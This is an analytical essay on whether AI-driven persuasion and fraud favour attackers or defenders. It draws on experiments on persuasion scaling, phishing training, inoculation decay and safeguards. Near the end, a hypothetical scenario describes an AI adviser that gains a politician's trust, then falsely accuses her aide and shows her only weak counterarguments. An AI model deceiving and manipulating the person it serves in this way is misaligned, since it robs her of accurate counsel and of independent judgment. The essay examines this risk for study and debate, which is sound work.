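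A superficial change may remove a weakness, but a fix may not exist if the weakness is fundamental to the system. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders can detect the attack, whether detection is enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack is so powerful it would overwhelm any defense. How hard a fix is to spread depends on whether someone can impose it centrally or many people have to act, and on how willing people are to adopt it.

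Software does well on both counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other fields do worse. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. A drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and strike it at many points, so defenders can't simply block its path. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only completely effective remedy was to replace the locks in each building and give up having a master key.

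Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often interferes with social systems. AI automates activities that normally take human intelligence, such as speaking and writing, so it can replace a person in a phone call, an email exchange or an online bank. The weakness that misuse exploits may be an ordinary and useful part of social life.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. Nobody can remove this habit with an update, and people would lose something valuable without it. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that it is enough to "warn society" about machine-written text, because general suspicion does harm of its own.

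Detection solves only part of the problem. Software might recognize an artificial voice, but using it to protect telephone calls could require surveillance and a lot of computing power, and could cause false alarms about ordinary conversations. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" describes a test with Grover, a model that generates fake news articles. After the articles that Grover's detector caught were filtered out, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector had trained on many of them.

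Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. They claim that social weaknesses are harder to patch on average, but they expect some technical, institutional or behavioral solution to work in many cases. They also tentatively conclude that in AI, publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question, partly because tools built for defense may also help attackers.

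Their argument rests on examples rather than measured costs, so it can't show how much harder social systems are to protect. But it gives a good reason to expect saturation to come later in persuasion than in software. Even if researchers found a reliable defense against voice imitation, millions of people would have to start using it.

### Fixes that people adopt late

Software patches also spread slowly once they leave the programmer. Lohn and Jackson report that 78 percent of vulnerabilities have a patch before anyone discloses them, but that for about half of all vulnerabilities, it takes about 100 days for half of the affected systems to install it. They model the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after a patch becomes available as

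*U*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/144)

After 55 days, 68 percent of systems are still open. If people installed patches five times faster, the figure would be 15 percent.

Attackers also need time to write a working attack. Lohn and Jackson combine this delay with the delay in patching for flaws that became public before a patch existed. The share of systems that an attacker could exploit reaches 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year. Writing every patch instantly would reduce these figures only slightly, while installing patches faster would reduce them much more. In persuasion, a better training course is like a patch finished sooner, and it does little good if most people never take it.

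Some defenders are much slower than average. They rely on old software, have too few security staff and delay basic precautions. Murphy and Stone, who call them "trailing-edge organizations", cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

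Large organizations don't always fix flaws quickly. The American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and started patching at once, but it overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down at the end of July. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems.

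Murphy and Stone think many weak organizations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. AI could remove this protection by making each additional attack cheaper, though this is a forecast. The same reasoning applies to people. A person with modest savings may be safe from elaborate fraud today only because no con artist would spend weeks on her. If software can do the research for almost nothing, she becomes worth attacking, even though her defenses are no weaker.

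Late adopters also limit what a high average level of defense can achieve. A bank may cover nearly all its openings while its customers cover hardly any of theirs. An attacker who doesn't care whose money they take can target whoever adopts defenses last.

### The cost of keeping coverage

An installed patch usually stays installed, but people forget what they have learned, and trained employees leave. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how this affects saturation. Suppose there are *N* openings. Each year a fraction *δ* of the existing coverage lapses, and then the defender covers *d* openings. If *C* is the number covered after one year's work, the number after the next year's is

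*C*′ = min{*N*, (1 − *δ*) × *C* + *d*}

Coverage settles at the smaller of *N* and *d*/*δ*, where the defender replaces each year exactly what lapses. With 10 openings and 4 covered each year, starting from none, the results are:

| Share that lapses each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 7 | 9.25 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
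| 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Saturation requires *d* to be at least *δN*. The defender must cover 5 openings a year if half the coverage lapses each year, or 10 if all of it lapses. More investment can bring saturation, but the defender has to keep investing every year to maintain it. An attacker who finds every opening covered one year can wait for the coverage to lapse.

A growing number of openings is a harder problem. If half the coverage still lapses each year and the defender covers 4 openings a year, doubling the number of openings from 10 to 20 leaves 8 of 20 covered instead of 8 of 10.

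### How quickly inoculation fades

Maertens and colleagues measured how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one, people read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change and later saw a misleading petition against it. Others played Bad News or watched the video on emotional language. Some received a booster, a repeated or related lesson, after about nine days. The differences from people who had received no inoculation, in standard deviations, were:

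| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on one issue | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. The game had the largest effect at first but no reliable effect nine days later, although the data are consistent with a small remaining benefit. The video had a smaller initial effect than the game but kept 78 percent of it for a month in this experiment. But according to the paper's discussion section, the effect of videos stops being significant within two weeks.

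The best predictor of whether the lesson still worked was how much of it people remembered. The most effective booster for the video reminded viewers how to spot emotional manipulation. A booster that only warned them of the danger improved neither their memory nor their motivation. Keeping people prepared therefore seems to require teaching the content again, which takes more of their time than a general warning.

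If the video's effect continued to shrink at the rate of its first month, only about 5 percent would remain after a year. In the upkeep model, *δ* would then be about 0.95, and a defender with 10 techniques to cover would have to teach nearly all of them again every year. The comparison is rough, because effect size isn't the same as coverage and forgetting may slow after several boosters. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier result in which a game's benefit disappeared after two months without follow-up but lasted three months when researchers tested the players repeatedly. Short tests may therefore help maintain the benefit with little effort.

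Reaching people is easier than Shevlane and Dafoe's argument might suggest. More than 5 million YouTube users in the United States saw the inoculation videos as advertisements, and similar videos in a German campaign got over 42 million views. But the researchers measured the effect on YouTube users for only about a day. Showing one video to 5 million people every month would take 60 million views a year, and each video covers only one manipulation technique. The benefit to each viewer would still be modest, and researchers dispute whether inoculation improves discernment at all.

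### What phishing training achieves

Workplace phishing training is a more realistic test, because employees receive the messages during their normal work. In the 2023 experiment that Ho and colleagues analyzed, the hospital system UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, each of which had a general version and a version specific to the email. Control group members who clicked saw only an error page.

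Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or only about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails. The effect is statistically reliable, and the relative reduction estimated with the statistical model is 9.5 percent. Click rates differed by up to 29 percentage points depending on the email. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security training did no better than those who had completed it many months before.

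One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Only employees who clicked saw the material, and in a typical exercise that was about a tenth of the staff. They completed only 24 percent of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. In the groups given interactive training, those who completed it were 19 percent less likely to click later than those who did not, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Even if the interactive training caused the whole difference and everyone completed it, the average click rate would fall only from about 12.7 to about 10 percent.

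More training might not help either. Employees who completed several of the static pages became more likely to click, although people who click often also have more opportunities to complete training. Hydari and colleagues similarly found that employees at their university who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may make people bolder. But pages that explained how a message plays on emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the tendency to click again.

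These results seem to conflict with the long-term trend. Lohn and Jackson report that phishing click rates have fallen from about 25 percent to about 3 percent, and they credit education programs and general digital literacy. If training caused most of that fall, defenders have covered a much larger share of the openings than the hospital experiment suggests.

The hospital experiment and the historical trend measure different things. The experiment tested the benefit of one kind of extra training for staff who already took a yearly course and lived in a society where phishing is well known. General familiarity with phishing may have produced most of the improvement before the experiment began. The trend has no control group. Click rates at the hospital ranged from 1.8 to 30.8 percent depending on the email, so a change in the emails that organizations use could produce a fall as large as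 the historical one. People have probably become better at spotting phishing, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

Even a click rate of 3 percent is far from covering every opening when an attacker can write to thousands of people and needs only one of them to click. The hospital results make it unlikely that defenders could cover every opening by training people in this way. But the results come from one organization and count only clicks, so they don't show that training is useless against every kind of manipulation.

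### Guarding actions instead of beliefs

Defenders can also accept that some people will believe a false message, and try to stop the belief from causing harm. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) defines a defense as successful if the attack doesn't meaningfully damage people's decisions, even if they see some hostile messages.

Ho and colleagues favor technical safeguards, such as password managers and hardware security keys, over more training. Even if a fraudulent email convinces an employee to open a perfect copy of her bank's login page, a password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct website will leave the box empty. With a hardware security key, a stolen password is not enough to log in. Neither safeguard depends on judging whether a message sounds honest. But they protect against only some kinds of phishing and can be inconvenient to use.

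Organizations can protect other decisions with rules, such as requiring a second person to approve payments, delaying large transfers, or confirming requests through another channel. In the case of the imitated chief executive, the employee could have called back on a number the company already had. If the company required such a call before paying, it would not need to teach anyone to distrust voices, because a voice alone would not be enough to authorize a payment.

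This makes the surface much smaller. The firm with 30 million combinations of person, decision, channel, moment and technique had only 5 decisions worth attacking. A rule that protects one of those decisions works for every employee, on every day, whatever story the attacker tells. Rules also don't fade as quickly as memories. If a tenth of them lapse each year because staff stop following them, the firm needs to renew only one rule every two years under the upkeep model. Saturation looks achievable for decisions that are few, easy to define, and under someone's control.

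The protection is weaker if an attacker can deceive both people. If a fraudulent request fools each of two approvers 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, it fools both 1 percent of the time. But the rate may stay close to 10 percent if the same forged documents convince them both. An attack through several channels, like the one on the senior researcher, could also supply the confirmation the rule requires. The second check therefore needs a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a telephone number from the company's own records.

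Safeguards also inconvenience honest people. A one-day delay on every transfer would stop some frauds but hold up every legitimate payment. If a bank delays only transfers above $1,000, a fraudster can ask for fifty payments of $1,000 instead of one of $50,000. He can also persuade a manager to waive the rule, so decisions about exceptions need protection too. And organizations have to adopt the safeguards. The British figures on two-factor authentication suggest that many are slow to do so.

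A victim who trusts the manipulator may defeat the safeguard herself. If she believes that a man she met online loves her, she will confirm the transfer from her own phone and wait the required day. The confirmation proves who she is but not that she has judged the request well. The delay helps only if she learns something new in that time, or if someone she trusts has a chance to speak to her.

Many decisions have no place for a safeguard. A voter doesn't need anyone's approval to choose a candidate, and a free society would not want to require it. The same is true of whom people befriend, what they read and which institutions they trust. *Cognitive Warfare* lists institutional trust and social cohesion among the things defenders have to preserve over the long term. A campaign could gradually weaken both without causing a payment or login that a rule could block.

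## What extra investment buys the persuader and the defender

Requiring a second signature can protect a payment, but there is no similar safeguard for a vote or a friendship. For beliefs and choices like these, the balance depends on how far a persuader can move people and how much of that movement a defense can prevent. Most measurements come from experiments with AI systems and political opinions. AI systems are convenient to study because researchers can compare models of very different sizes, but can't make a human speaker ten times as capable.

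### Larger models and single messages

Researchers often measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models, from 70 million parameters to an assumed 300 billion. Each model wrote messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. The 25,982 participants, all US adults, each read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing. They then rated how much they agreed with the position the messages argued for.

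A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase. Returns like these are logarithmic:

*G*(*A*) = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*A*)

*G* is the movement in opinion, *A* is the persuader's investment, *a* is the effect of a single unit of investment, and *b* is the gain in *G* from each tenfold increase in investment. Increasing a model's size from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters raises *G* no more than increasing it from 1 billion to 10 billion, although it adds ten times as many parameters.

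The real returns may be smaller still. A log-logistic curve, which flattens toward a ceiling, fitted the data somewhat better than the logarithm. It predicts a gain of only 1.25 points from growing a model from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion, compared with 5.8 for the logarithm. One possible reason for the flattening is that larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote readable messages that stayed on topic and argued the assigned side. The largest models already did this every time, so they had no room to improve at it. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their design can't confirm this explanation. But models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the leading commercial models of early 2024, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

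### What works better than size

A conversation can be more persuasive than a single message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated a position, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive.

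*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The experiments in *Science* were much larger, so they are better evidence on this point, at least for the models and issues they covered.

They also separated several ways a persuader could invest:

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
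|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the individual | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The reward model was a second AI system that predicted how much each candidate reply would change the person's mind. At every turn it picked the best of at least 12. The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that this selection raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

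Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, so a persuader has to multiply computing power by more than four to gain one point. Instructing the model to use facts adds as much as multiplying computing power by about 28, and it costs almost nothing. Changes to how a model is trained after its main training can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points.

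Improvements such as better instructions take little extra computing power, so they count as extra investment only if investment is measured by capability. This makes it harder to describe the returns with a single curve. The persuader can also make each improvement only once. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate for the best combination was about 26 points.

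The small effect of personal information is more disputed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts it with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. A conversation already adapts to what the person says, so a profile may add less. Personal details could matter much more in fraud, where knowing the name of a firm's supplier may make a false invoice believable.

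### What training buys a human persuader

People can invest in persuasion through practice, research and experience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared these investments with AI in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for British policy positions by text:

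| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

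The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said instead. Afterward, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Within the same experiment, AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The table's figure of 4.6 comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.

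AI went from outperforming coached debaters to exactly matching them when the researchers held it to roughly their speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and the limits changed speed and length together, so the results don't show exactly why more claims persuade. They do suggest that investment in AI mostly increases how much it can say.

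In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. So AI's advantage can extend from opinions to actions, although the sums were tiny.

### The limit on attention

Every word from a persuader takes time to read. In the 2026 experiments, a typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Six AI messages of 294 words make about 1,760 words, or more than seven minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. If the AI doubled the length of its messages, reading them properly would take up the whole conversation. By these rough figures, a persuader that relies on volume may already be close to the limit of what its target can read.

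The limit is tighter outside an experiment, because the participants were paid to take part and a voter can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe attention as a critical bottleneck, since the long, dense conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have. None of their experiments tested this by measuring how long people would talk to a political chatbot without being paid. Competition makes the problem worse for persuaders, because if ten campaigns all buy better systems, they still have to share the same audience's limited time.

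The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed participants in the first three contests between AI and humans, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A persuader who needs a lasting change may have to keep coming back, which requires the target's attention each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

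### Leveling off is different from losing

The attention limit is a reason to expect offense to level off by itself, but OD-scaling requires the attacker's success to fall eventually. It can fall only if defense improves faster than the attack. Without any defense, diminishing returns would still let success rise slowly if the curve is logarithmic, or hold it at a high level if there is a ceiling.

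An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a persuader who invests *A* units moves opinion by 4 + 1.6 × log₁₀(*A*) points, and the defense can block at most half of that. The share it blocks rises from zero to half as both sides grow from 1 unit to 100, and then stays there:

| Units invested by each side | Effect without a defense | Share blocked | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None | 4 |
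| 100 | 7.2 | Half | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | Half | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.6 | Half | 6.8 |

The defender gains first, because blocking improves faster than persuasion. Once blocking reaches its ceiling, the persuader gains from every further increase in investment. This is the reverse of OD-scaling, in which offense gains first and defense later. A ceiling on blocking is plausible wherever a filter has to let honest messages through.

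The growth from 1 to 100 units, taken alone, could misleadingly suggest that defense was winning. To bring the net effect back to 4 points, the defense would have to block 62 percent at 10,000 units and 71 percent at a million. Because the attack grows so slowly in this example, a defense that keeps improving even a little can keep the net effect level.

Nobody has shown that persuasion follows these numbers. The gain of 1.6 points is close to what the *Science* experiments found for a tenfold increase in computing power, but the starting effect of 4 points and the assumption that defense can block at most half are invented. Among commercial models alone, the measured gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it is uncertain whether more computing power makes the most capable systems more persuasive at all. The experiments also measured persuasion in general, not manipulation.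 If the persuader hits a ceiling too, the net effect would level off. For example, if an attack could never move opinion by more than 16 points and the defense blocked half, 8 points would remain however much both sides spent.

### A defender's attention runs out first

The target's limited attention restricts her defense more than it restricts the persuader. AI made about 37 checkable claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, she would need 74 minutes to check them all. A persuader can double the number of claims at almost no cost, but that also doubles the time she needs to check them. More money can't add hours to her day, and checking takes time away from everything else she does.

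Without checking, people barely noticed inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Software doesn't have this shortage of time. For the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, far more than human fact-checkers could have handled. On a sample that professionals also rated, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84. An assistant that did the same during a conversation could check every claim as it arrived. Some people already check claims with AI, for instance by asking the chatbot Grok in public discussions on X whether something is true.

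But correcting false claims may remove only a small part of the persuasion. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made about 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Across the instructions the researchers tested, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If an assistant removed the roughly seven inaccurate claims and nothing else changed, the effect would fall by about 2 points out of 15.9. This estimate is crude, because it treats a correlation as a cause and ignores that a listener who saw several corrections might stop trusting the persuader altogether. Still, telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so most of the effect doesn't seem to come from false claims.

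A checker may also have less to correct as models improve, because a persuader that can choose among thousands of true facts may not need any false ones. In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in those experiments, and 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy test. This result covers only one model at one point in time.

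An assistant could instead warn people about what the other side is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect. This is more encouraging than Gallegos and colleagues' earlier finding that labeling a message as AI-written made no significant difference. The two results are compatible because knowing that a machine wrote a message is different from knowing that the message is meant to change your mind.

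But most of the information that people resisted from this chatbot was accurate, so part of the warning's effect may have been to make them doubt true claims. A defender also probably gains little from spending more on disclosure once people know that the chatbot wants to persuade them.

Assistants that supply information may have more room to improve. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. An assistant that only matches a search could still be valuable if it answers faster, because the defender is short of time. To measure the defender's returns directly, researchers would have to put people in conversation with a manipulator, give them assistants of increasing capability, and measure how much manipulation and how much honest persuasion succeeded at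 each level.

### When good checking is expensive

Running a capable AI system also costs money, and it costs more the longer the system works on a problem. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, considers how this could affect the balance in cyber conflict. AI has helped defenders so far because most automated security tools needed little computing power. If the best systems remain expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across their whole attack surface, while attackers can still afford to use them against one part of it.

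The argument applies to persuasion by analogy. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 messages a day and a thorough AI check costs $2 per message, or $20,000 a day in total. A fraudster who spends $200 on a single message to the finance director has spent a hundred times as much on that message as the firm has. To match him on every message, the firm would have to spend $2 million a day.

The firm can narrow the difference by screening most messages cheaply and examining only the suspicious ones closely, or by saving its most expensive checks for requests to move money. A central filter can also spread the cost of one check over every recipient of the same message. None of this helps much against a slow, friendly conversation that makes no request for months, because nothing flags it for closer attention.

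Concentrating resources on one target may also be worth less in persuasion than in hacking. In software, more searching can turn up a flaw that opens the whole system. For political opinions, the *Science* experiments imply that a hundredfold increase in the computing power behind a model adds about 3.2 points. If that holds more widely, an attacker who spends his entire budget on one target will soon be wasting most of it. Fraud may be different, because research on one person can reveal something that makes her believe a story she would otherwise have rejected. The cost argument therefore seems stronger for targeted fraud than for political persuasion. CNAS itself says that neither side's advantage is predetermined, since research and policy can influence which tools develop.

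### Gradual change or trusted advisers

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay written when GPT-3 was new, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected a moderate shift toward offense. He thought persuasion tools would improve slowly and defenses would improve too, so people's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He labeled the essay speculation and did not rule out more extreme outcomes.

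He also gave reasons why the tools might pull ahead. People have learned to recognize old forms of propaganda, but a system that learns from a whole population at once gets feedback much faster than past propagandists did. He guessed that there was plenty of room for improvement, because some strategies work only after being refined on more conversations than any human ever has. He thought even a tool that made requests 30 percent more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

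The later experiments partly test the guess about room for improvement. The reward model in the *Science* study, trained on 56,283 conversations, added 2.32 points for open-source models and 0.63 for commercial ones. These gains support gradual progress more than a sudden leap. But the reward model could choose only among replies that followed the same instructions, and the researchers think it would probably do better if it could choose across strategies.

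A different worry, published online in 2026, is that an AI system could gain influence mainly by being useful. In a hypothetical case, a politician's AI adviser has been right about a hundred things, including some on which she overruled it and regretted it. It then tells her, falsely, that a longtime aide is secretly working against her, in the same helpful tone it used when it was right. Her staff used the same AI, so their reports seem to confirm the claim. When she asks for evidence against the claim, the adviser shows her the weakest arguments it can find.

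This adviser would escape the limit on attention, because a good adviser saves the politician time and decides what she reads, whereas a political chatbot has to compete for her time. None of the experiments measured this kind of influence, since their persuaders were strangers who had about fifteen minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The return curves for short conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how much influence an adviser can gain through years of good advice.

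A commenter on the argument replied that governments already depend on biased technical advisers, who exaggerate threats in their own fields and have political leanings. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless leaders can no longer understand the issues and have to defer on everything. On that view, the danger is better described as deference to a more competent system than as persuasion.

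The author answered that human advisers have been tolerable because each could influence only a few decision makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI adviser could serve many decision makers at once and summarize most of what they read. By the end, the two mostly disagreed about how capable the systems would be and how much thinking people would hand over. Experience with human advisers is reassuring as long as leaders keep independent sources of information, but much less so if the same system supplies the advice, the summaries and the counterarguments.

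### If the defending assistant is unreliable

An assistant that protects someone from manipulation can also mislead her, because she has learned to trust it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that manipulators try to influence 100 of her decisions and would succeed in 20 if she relied on her own judgment. An assistant that stops 80 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded reduces this to 4. If the assistant itself misleads her on 3 other decisions, the total is 7, still far fewer than 20.

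However, she may stop checking for manipulation herself because the assistant does it for her. Manipulators might then succeed 40 times if the assistant blocked nothing. The assistant cuts this to 8, and its own 3 errors bring the total to 11, still fewer than before she had the assistant. But if it fails completely for a while, or an attacker learns how to get past it, she faces all 40, twice as many as before.

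The errors are more serious when someone can choose them. Millions of people may rely on the same model, so whoever changes its training or instructions can affect all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to those models. The supplier of a defensive assistant has similar power over which claims it flags and which it lets through. The assistant protects against many kinds of attack, but it also gives attackers a new target, which may be more valuable to them than any of the weaknesses it covers.

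Unreliable AI also hurts the defender more than the persuader. According to CNAS, cyber attackers who tolerate failures and collateral damage lose less from an unreliable system than defenders do. Similarly, a fraudster whose AI writes nine absurd messages for every convincing one may still make money, but a bank will soon have to switch off an assistant that wrongly blocks one payment in ten.

A second assistant from a different supplier would help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may miss many of the same messages. For the most important decisions, a person can protect herself against her own assistant by confirming what it tells her with a source it doesn't control. This takes time, so she can do it only for a few decisions.

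## How many people must be persuaded, and how large campaigns expose themselves

A defense that stops four out of five attempts at manipulation may defeat a campaign that has to change thousands of votes but hardly affect an intruder who needs only one employee to make a mistake. Approaching more people also raises an attacker's risk of discovery, since any of them might recognize the attempt and report it.

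### One success or thousands

If an attacker approaches *n* people and each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of working, an attacker who approaches 1,000 people has about a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one. A defense that halves each attempt's chance of working lowers this to about 39 percent, but the attacker can restore it to 63 percent by approaching 2,000 people. To lower it to 1 percent when the attacker approaches 1,000 people, the defense has to stop 99 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Doubling the number of messages costs very little when software writes them, while phishing training at UC San Diego Health reduced clicks by only about a tenth.

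Suppose a candidate trails by 20,000 votes in an election with a million voters. The campaign needs just over 10,000 voters to switch sides, since each switch closes the gap by two votes. Without any defense, it would persuade 1.5 percent of voters, or about 15,000, and win. A defense that stops 40 percent of these switches leaves 9,000, and the campaign fails. If voters decide independently, these totals would rarely vary by more than a few hundred, so the defense turns an almost certain success into an almost certain failure. The same 40 percent reduction has little effect on an attacker who needs only one success among 10,000 people, with a *p* of 0.001. That attacker's chance of success falls from more than 99.9 percent to 99.8 percent.

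Modest resistance is enough in the election because the campaign's success depends on the average voter, while an attacker who needs only one success depends on the most vulnerable people. Suppose that 990 of a firm's 1,000 employees never fall for a message and the other 10 fall for one message in ten. If every employee gets one message, the average success rate is still 0.001, and the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. Training the 990 further would not lower that chance, and an attacker who could identify the 10 would have the same chance with only 10 messages.

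Some elections are less safe. If the candidate trailed by only 200 votes, slightly more than 100 switched votes would change the result, and the defense would have to stop more than 99 percent of the 15,000. If most voters rely on the same news outlet or AI assistant, one failure there could mislead many of them at once, however resistant they are on average.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that attackers benefit first as investment grows depends on aggregative success, meaning that each successful attack adds to the attacker's gain. This condition holds for break-ins and many frauds, but not for most elections, where changing one vote achieves nothing. The argument therefore doesn't carry over to population-wide goals, because a small campaign may change too few minds to succeed even if its targets have no defense.

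### Why sending more messages can help the defender

Lohn and Jackson model a phishing attacker who wants at least one person in an organization to click, without any person or program reporting a message. They use three equations:

*P*infection = 1 − (1 − *P*click)^*N*

*P*no alert = (1 − (*P*human + *P*machine − *P*human × *P*machine))^*N*

*P*undetected = *P*infection × *P*no alert

*N* is the number of messages, and *P*click is the chance that a recipient clicks. *P*human is the chance that a person reports a message, and *P*machine is the chance that a program does. The subtraction avoids counting a message twice if both report it.

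For ordinary phishing, Lohn and Jackson use a click rate of 3 percent and assume that people report 1.5 percent of messages and software reports 1 percent. They then imagine an AI system that writes as well as a person who tailors each message to its target. The click rate rises to 30 percent, and people report only 0.5 percent. Finally, they add a strong detector that reports 25 percent of these better messages. The chances of undetected success are:

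| Messages sent | Ordinary phishing | Better writing | Better writing, strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% | 22% |
| 2 | 6% | 49% | 28% |
| 9 | 19% | 84% | 7% |
| 26 | 28% | 68% | Less than 0.1% |
| 100 | 8% | 22% | Almost 0 |

Each new message raises the chance of both a click and a report. At first the extra clicks matter more, but once a click is likely, further messages mostly add risk. The attacker does best with 26 messages in ordinary phishing, 9 with better writing and 2 against the strong detector.

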